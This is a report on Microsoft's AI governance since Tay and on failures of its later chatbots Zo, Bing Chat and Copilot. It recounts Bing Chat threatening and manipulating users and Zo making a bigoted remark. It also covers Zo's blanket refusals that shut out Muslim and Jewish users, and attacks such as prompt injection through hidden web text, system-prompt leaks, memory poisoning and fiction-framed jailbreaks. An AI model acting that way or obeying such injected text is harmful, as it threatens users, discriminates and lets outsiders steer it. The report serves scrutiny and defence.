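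Facial recognition influenced how Microsoft used its review process more clearly than Tay did. In 2018 the company faced criticism over the technology's accuracy and over its work for US immigration authorities. Its 2020 statement cites facial recognition as its example of a sensitive use that Aether had considered, and Crampton used the same example with ITPro to explain why Microsoft and its customers share responsibility. Microsoft has also said that it declined to build or deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. But the main disputes came after Aether's working group proposed its criteria in 2017, so they better explain how Microsoft applied the review process than why it created one.

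Much of Microsoft's AI governance came from older practices inside the company. Smith writes in *Governing AI* that Microsoft "didn't start from scratch" but borrowed from its practices in cybersecurity, privacy and digital safety. Microsoft's 2026 report adds that its commitment to human rights shaped the programme from the beginning, which would account for the human rights criterion. These influences explain the form of the reviews and rules more fully than Tay does. Tay may have affected the programme's timing and urgency, but this is harder to measure because the people who would have felt that urgency did not record it when they set up the programme.

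### The structure in 2026

The programme has grown well beyond what Microsoft had in 2020. A Responsible AI Council of senior executives meets every quarter under Smith and Kevin Scott, the executive who called Tay a catalyst. The Office of Responsible AI still runs the Sensitive Uses review. Smith counted roughly 600 cases between 2019 and May 2023, and by June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, with more than 450 in the final year. Aether again mainly advises on new technology.

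Microsoft limits some uses of AI before anyone reviews an individual project. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company distinguishes sensitive uses from "restricted" ones, which are defined by the office and usually carry specific limits on development or deployment. It also promises to pause work on an advanced model if it finds a serious risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

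A bot like Tay would now probably go through a different process. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of products and features that use generative AI. Employees answer factual questions about a product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply, so the process relies less on a team's ability to imagine the worst outcome. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. One of its specialties is "memory poisoning", in which someone manipulates a system into remembering false information. That is close to what users may have done to Tay, though Microsoft's current concern is with AI agents that carry out tasks for people.

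Microsoft also rebuilt the Responsible AI Standard over the past year, with core requirements for every system and extra ones for particular situations. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers bots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Tay did both, but the policy is mainly about emotional dependence. It requires teams to prevent a bot from behaving as though it were human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. These requirements would have been harder to meet for XiaoIce, which people used for companionship, than for Tay.

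On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft sets limits for the models that Microsoft develops itself, including bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and requires them to accept correction and shutdown. Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public comment. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was not yet using the code to train models and planned to publish a revised version late in the year to guide development from 2027.

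One part of the draft addresses the weakness that users exploited in Tay. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) explains that the core rules would take priority over users' preferences, and that models would have to resist attempts to change them through outside content. A model that followed these priorities could refuse to repeat a sentence that broke its rules, whoever asked. But Microsoft did not present the code as a lesson from Tay, and it cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents to justify the urgency.

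## Did later Microsoft chatbots avoid the same failure?

Neither Zo nor Bing Chat, the best-known chatbots Microsoft released after Tay, spent hours posting racist abuse to a public account at strangers' request the way Tay did. But Zo insulted a religion with almost no prompting, and Bing Chat threatened users months after testers had complained of similar behavior.

### Zo and its forbidden topics

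Microsoft started testing Zo on the messaging app Kik about nine months after it shut Tay down. Gizmodo dates the launch to 2018, but Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*, had already reported the test on 5 December 2016. Zo therefore came before the AI principles Microsoft adopted in 2018, and its makers applied what they had learned from Tay without such rules to follow.

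Zo used the same underlying technology as Tay, according to BuzzFeed News, though Microsoft called Zo's technology "more evolved". The most obvious change was a long list of subjects Zo would not discuss. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, a reporter asked whether Donald Trump was racist and whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, and Zo deflected both questions. It also refused to talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter, and after turning down politics four times, it suggested discussing who invented the pickle.

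The list made Zo harder to bait than Tay. Trolls also had less reason to try on Kik, because a reply there went to one person or a small group, whereas anyone could read Tay's tweets. Microsoft later put Zo on Twitter and other services.

The list failed in July 2017. When a BuzzFeed News reporter typed "Sarah Palin", Zo said that it did not discuss politics. The reporter then typed "healthcare", and Zo answered in its fourth message that most people "practice it peacefully but the quran is very violent", according to Raw Story's *Microsoft 'Zo' chatbot smears Qur'an as 'very violent'* (2017). When the reporter sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo offered an opinion on his capture.

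These replies suggest that the filter checked users' messages but not Zo's own answers. "Healthcare" was not a forbidden word, so the message reached the general reply system, which produced a sentence about religion. Bin Laden's name was apparently missing from the list. Tay's topic filter had the same weakness.

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so it could not blame trolls as it had with Tay. It had built Zo's personality from public conversations and some private chats, which are a more likely source of the remark. Microsoft said it objected to such replies because they would not encourage people to keep chatting, a concern more about the product's appeal than about the effect on Muslims. It also said the replies were rare and that it had acted to stop them, and it kept Zo running.

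Avoiding whole subjects also caused harm. A writer who tried Zo for more than a year described the results in Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. When she told Zo that she sometimes got bullied, it replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she said she got bullied for being Muslim, it told her it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted happily about going to church. The filter meant to prevent bigotry thus treated Jewish and Muslim users worse than Christian ones, even though Microsoft's principles by then included fairness and inclusiveness.

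Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation" and was still refining Zo's boundaries. Zo became less abrupt about some terms soon after Quartz asked for comment. Quartz describes a less drastic defence at Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots. Its bots can remember what someone tells them within one conversation, but a person must approve anything they retain for everyone. The company says 4chan users tried several times to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and failed. Human approval would have blocked one of the ways Tay picked up abuse, but it would not have removed the prejudice already in Zo's training data. Microsoft retired Zo in 2019.

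### How Bing Chat went wrong

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited number of people on 7 February 2023. The search assistant, code-named Sydney internally, was built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that executives at the launch event talked at length about their safeguards but gave little detail.

Within days, users were publishing alarming conversations. In a two-hour chat with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, the bot said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* mentions that the bot threatened to ruin someone and said it wanted to steal nuclear codes.

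Microsoft gave two explanations in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week. In chats of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the user's tone, so someone who pressed it about dark thoughts was likely to get dark answers. Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

Tay could learn one person's words and use them in another person's conversation, but Bing Chat did not learn in that way. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), each time the model answered, it received the user's message, the recent conversation, standing instructions from Microsoft, and the top search results. An hour of provocation could therefore distort the rest of one chat without changing what the bot told anyone else.

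Strangers could also influence Bing's chatbot through its search results. Marvin von Hagen had posted the bot's hidden instructions on Twitter, and when he later asked it what it thought of him, it found his tweet and called him a threat. Someone else built a web page with invisible text that brought back the Sydney persona when Bing read it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model will read. Unlike data poisoning, it doesn't alter the model, but it lets outsiders steer a chatbot through text its makers never checked.

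| | Tay | Zo | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after release | Reused users' words with other people | Learned from conversations, with staff reviewing complaints | Drew on the current chat and the web; staff updated the system |
| Who provoked it | Trolls, partly coordinated | A reporter, with little effort | Reporters and curious users, often in long chats |
| Audience | Anyone on Twitter | Mostly people in private chats | One user, who could publish the chat |
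| First response | Shutdown after about 16 hours | Adjustments to its replies | Limits on chat length after ten days |
| Outcome | Withdrawn | Ran until 2019 | Stayed online; limits later loosened |

Bing Chat also had better filters than its predecessors. Microsoft used classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, to look for harmful content in both users' messages and the bot's replies. If they flagged a reply, the system could withhold it or change the subject. Checking replies closed the gap that had let Zo's remark about the Quran through. But a filter for harmful content could easily miss a declaration of love, because it contains no hateful or violent language.

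Microsoft's main remedy was to limit users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, as reported in TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. Brad Smith told CBS News that the bot had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of conversation Microsoft had not anticipated, and that engineers fixed the problem within 24 hours. Like Zo's list of topics, the limits prevented ordinary conversations as well as bad ones. Microsoft later raised the limit to 30 exchanges per session.

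### What Microsoft knew before the launch

Microsoft has described far more thorough testing for Bing Chat than for Tay. In late summer 2022, staff from Microsoft and OpenAI began red-teaming GPT-4 without added safeguards, trying to make it produce harmful answers. Other experts then red-teamed the Bing application itself. Microsoft says dozens of specialists spent hundreds of hours on this before the release. The company also simulated conversations in which a chatbot played the user, and used GPT-4 to label the harmful ones after checking that its labels agreed with people's.

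Aether examined GPT-4 separately, in what Horvitz calls a "Laser" study. In these studies, experts from across the company spend weeks or months analysing a new technology and then report to senior leaders. The GPT-4 study covered a pre-release version and gave product teams guidance months before the model became generally available. GPT-4's general release came in March 2023, after Bing Chat's launch, so the Bing team may have had less time than that to use the guidance. Horvitz doesn't say whether the study warned about long conversations.

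Users had already run into the problem in India, where Microsoft had been testing a chat feature since late 2020, at first with earlier models. In November 2022, a user there reported on a Microsoft forum that the bot had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Semafor found that another user had asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and that a customer service representative did not seem to know what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, tweeted after the launch that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

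This weakens Microsoft's best defence. According to Fortune (2023), Kevin Scott told Roose that problems like his would be "impossible to discover in the lab", and Peter Lee had made a similar case after Tay for learning in public. But Microsoft had already tried the bot on the public, and it launched the product more widely without acting on those users' warning. Smith's 24 hours also look less impressive, because the fix came about three months after the forum post.

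Other warnings are harder to assess. OpenAI warned Microsoft that the model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Roach summarizes in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Roach infers that Microsoft ignored the warning, but Microsoft could have considered it and judged its safeguards sufficient. Microsoft's own ethicists had objected in 2022 that such a chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to a New York Times article that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Microsoft overrode these internal doubts, but the ethicists had not predicted a chatbot that threatened people.

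Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint "deployment safety board" to examine new models before release. In the most damaging report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he had been told that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He added that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. In the version carried by NZ Herald, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. An amended version, copied by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says Shaw "initially denied" the claims.

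Two later investigations supported Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal that Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell his directors. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam writes that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 only after that article, but the amended wording from 2024 suggests that the company had changed its account earlier. Microsoft has said that the joint board reviewed GPT-4 before release, which is compatible with Kokotajlo's account if the review took place after the Indian test began.

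### Copilot in 2024

In February 2024, users found prompts that made Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, threaten people and encourage suicide. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft investigated. The company said people had deliberately worked around its safety filters and that nobody would see such replies when using Copilot as intended.

This was closer to the Tay incident than the Sydney episode had been, because users again set out to make the bot misbehave. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against AI, explained to Fortune why this is hard to prevent with filters. A chatbot will probably refuse to explain how to build a bomb from household materials, but it might give the instructions if asked to write a scene in which a character secretly collects those materials.

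Microsoft's answer reasonably describes how rare the problem was, but it doesn't excuse a failure to prepare for it. The Sensitive Uses criteria also cover misuse, and Tay had shown eight years earlier that some people would treat breaking a chatbot as a game.

### The dispute over whether reviews work

Critics think commercial pressure outweighed the lesson of Tay. HeraldNet's *Worse than wrong, Microsoft’s ‘Sydney’ is too convincing* argues that Microsoft "should have known better" after promising in 2016 to test AI in public only with great caution. Critics quoted in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* say that more laboratory testing might have exposed the chatbot's problems in long chats. That seems right, since finding them only required chatting for long enough.

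The critics' best evidence about Microsoft's internal workings comes from the New York Times article. Its reporters drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google, who said the companies had become more willing to take risks after OpenAI's ChatGPT succeeded. Five people said Microsoft did not consistently enforce the guidelines from its Office of Responsible AI. In March 2023, a month after Bing Chat came out, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later. Because he wrote it after the launch, the email shows the mood inside Microsoft but doesn't explain why the company approved Bing Chat.

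Microsoft also broke up its Ethics and Society team, moving most members elsewhere in October 2022 and laying off the rest in March 2023. Those remaining members had been documenting concerns about Bing, including that people might mistake it for a human. Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office of Responsible AI, later argued that no single team could meet the company's objectives, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*. She told The New York Times that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Spreading the work across teams may well be sensible, but dismissing those members weeks after Sydney made headlines was a poor way to show that Microsoft wanted to hear objections.

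Microsoft believes reviews reduce harm before a launch and help the company correct what they miss. Crampton said that years of work on AI ethics had let it "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft also quotes her as saying that it invited a small group first because it expected new problems to emerge. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi putting the case more bluntly: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." The company has since centralized its release reviews, so one group of experts checks how product teams have handled risks before, during and after a launch. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* says this makes weaknesses easier to find across its products.

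A few public failures can't settle how well these reviews work overall, because products that reviewers fixed or stopped would not have made the news. Many uneventful launches prove little either, since a harmless product would have launched without incident anyway. Sydney's behavior is weak evidence against the system, because even a good review would miss some faults in a technology as new as GPT-4. The overlooked complaints and the unapproved test are stronger evidence, because they suggest that Microsoft could go ahead without listening to users or waiting for reviewers.

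Some evidence also favors Microsoft. Bing Chat had testers in 169 countries in its first week, and many tried to provoke it, but its most notorious replies were menacing or bizarre rather than racist. The filters may have stopped the kind of abuse that made Tay infamous, though OpenAI's training of GPT-4 could account for much of the difference.

Outsiders could judge the reviews better if Microsoft published what its reviewers found and changed, or let an independent party examine their work. Smith told CBS News in 2023 that he would probably support a regulator for digital technology. In October 2026 he urged governments to introduce rules on independent assessments of AI systems, according to *Microsoft CEO Urges 'Emergency Brake' For AI Research* (Ghosh, 2026).
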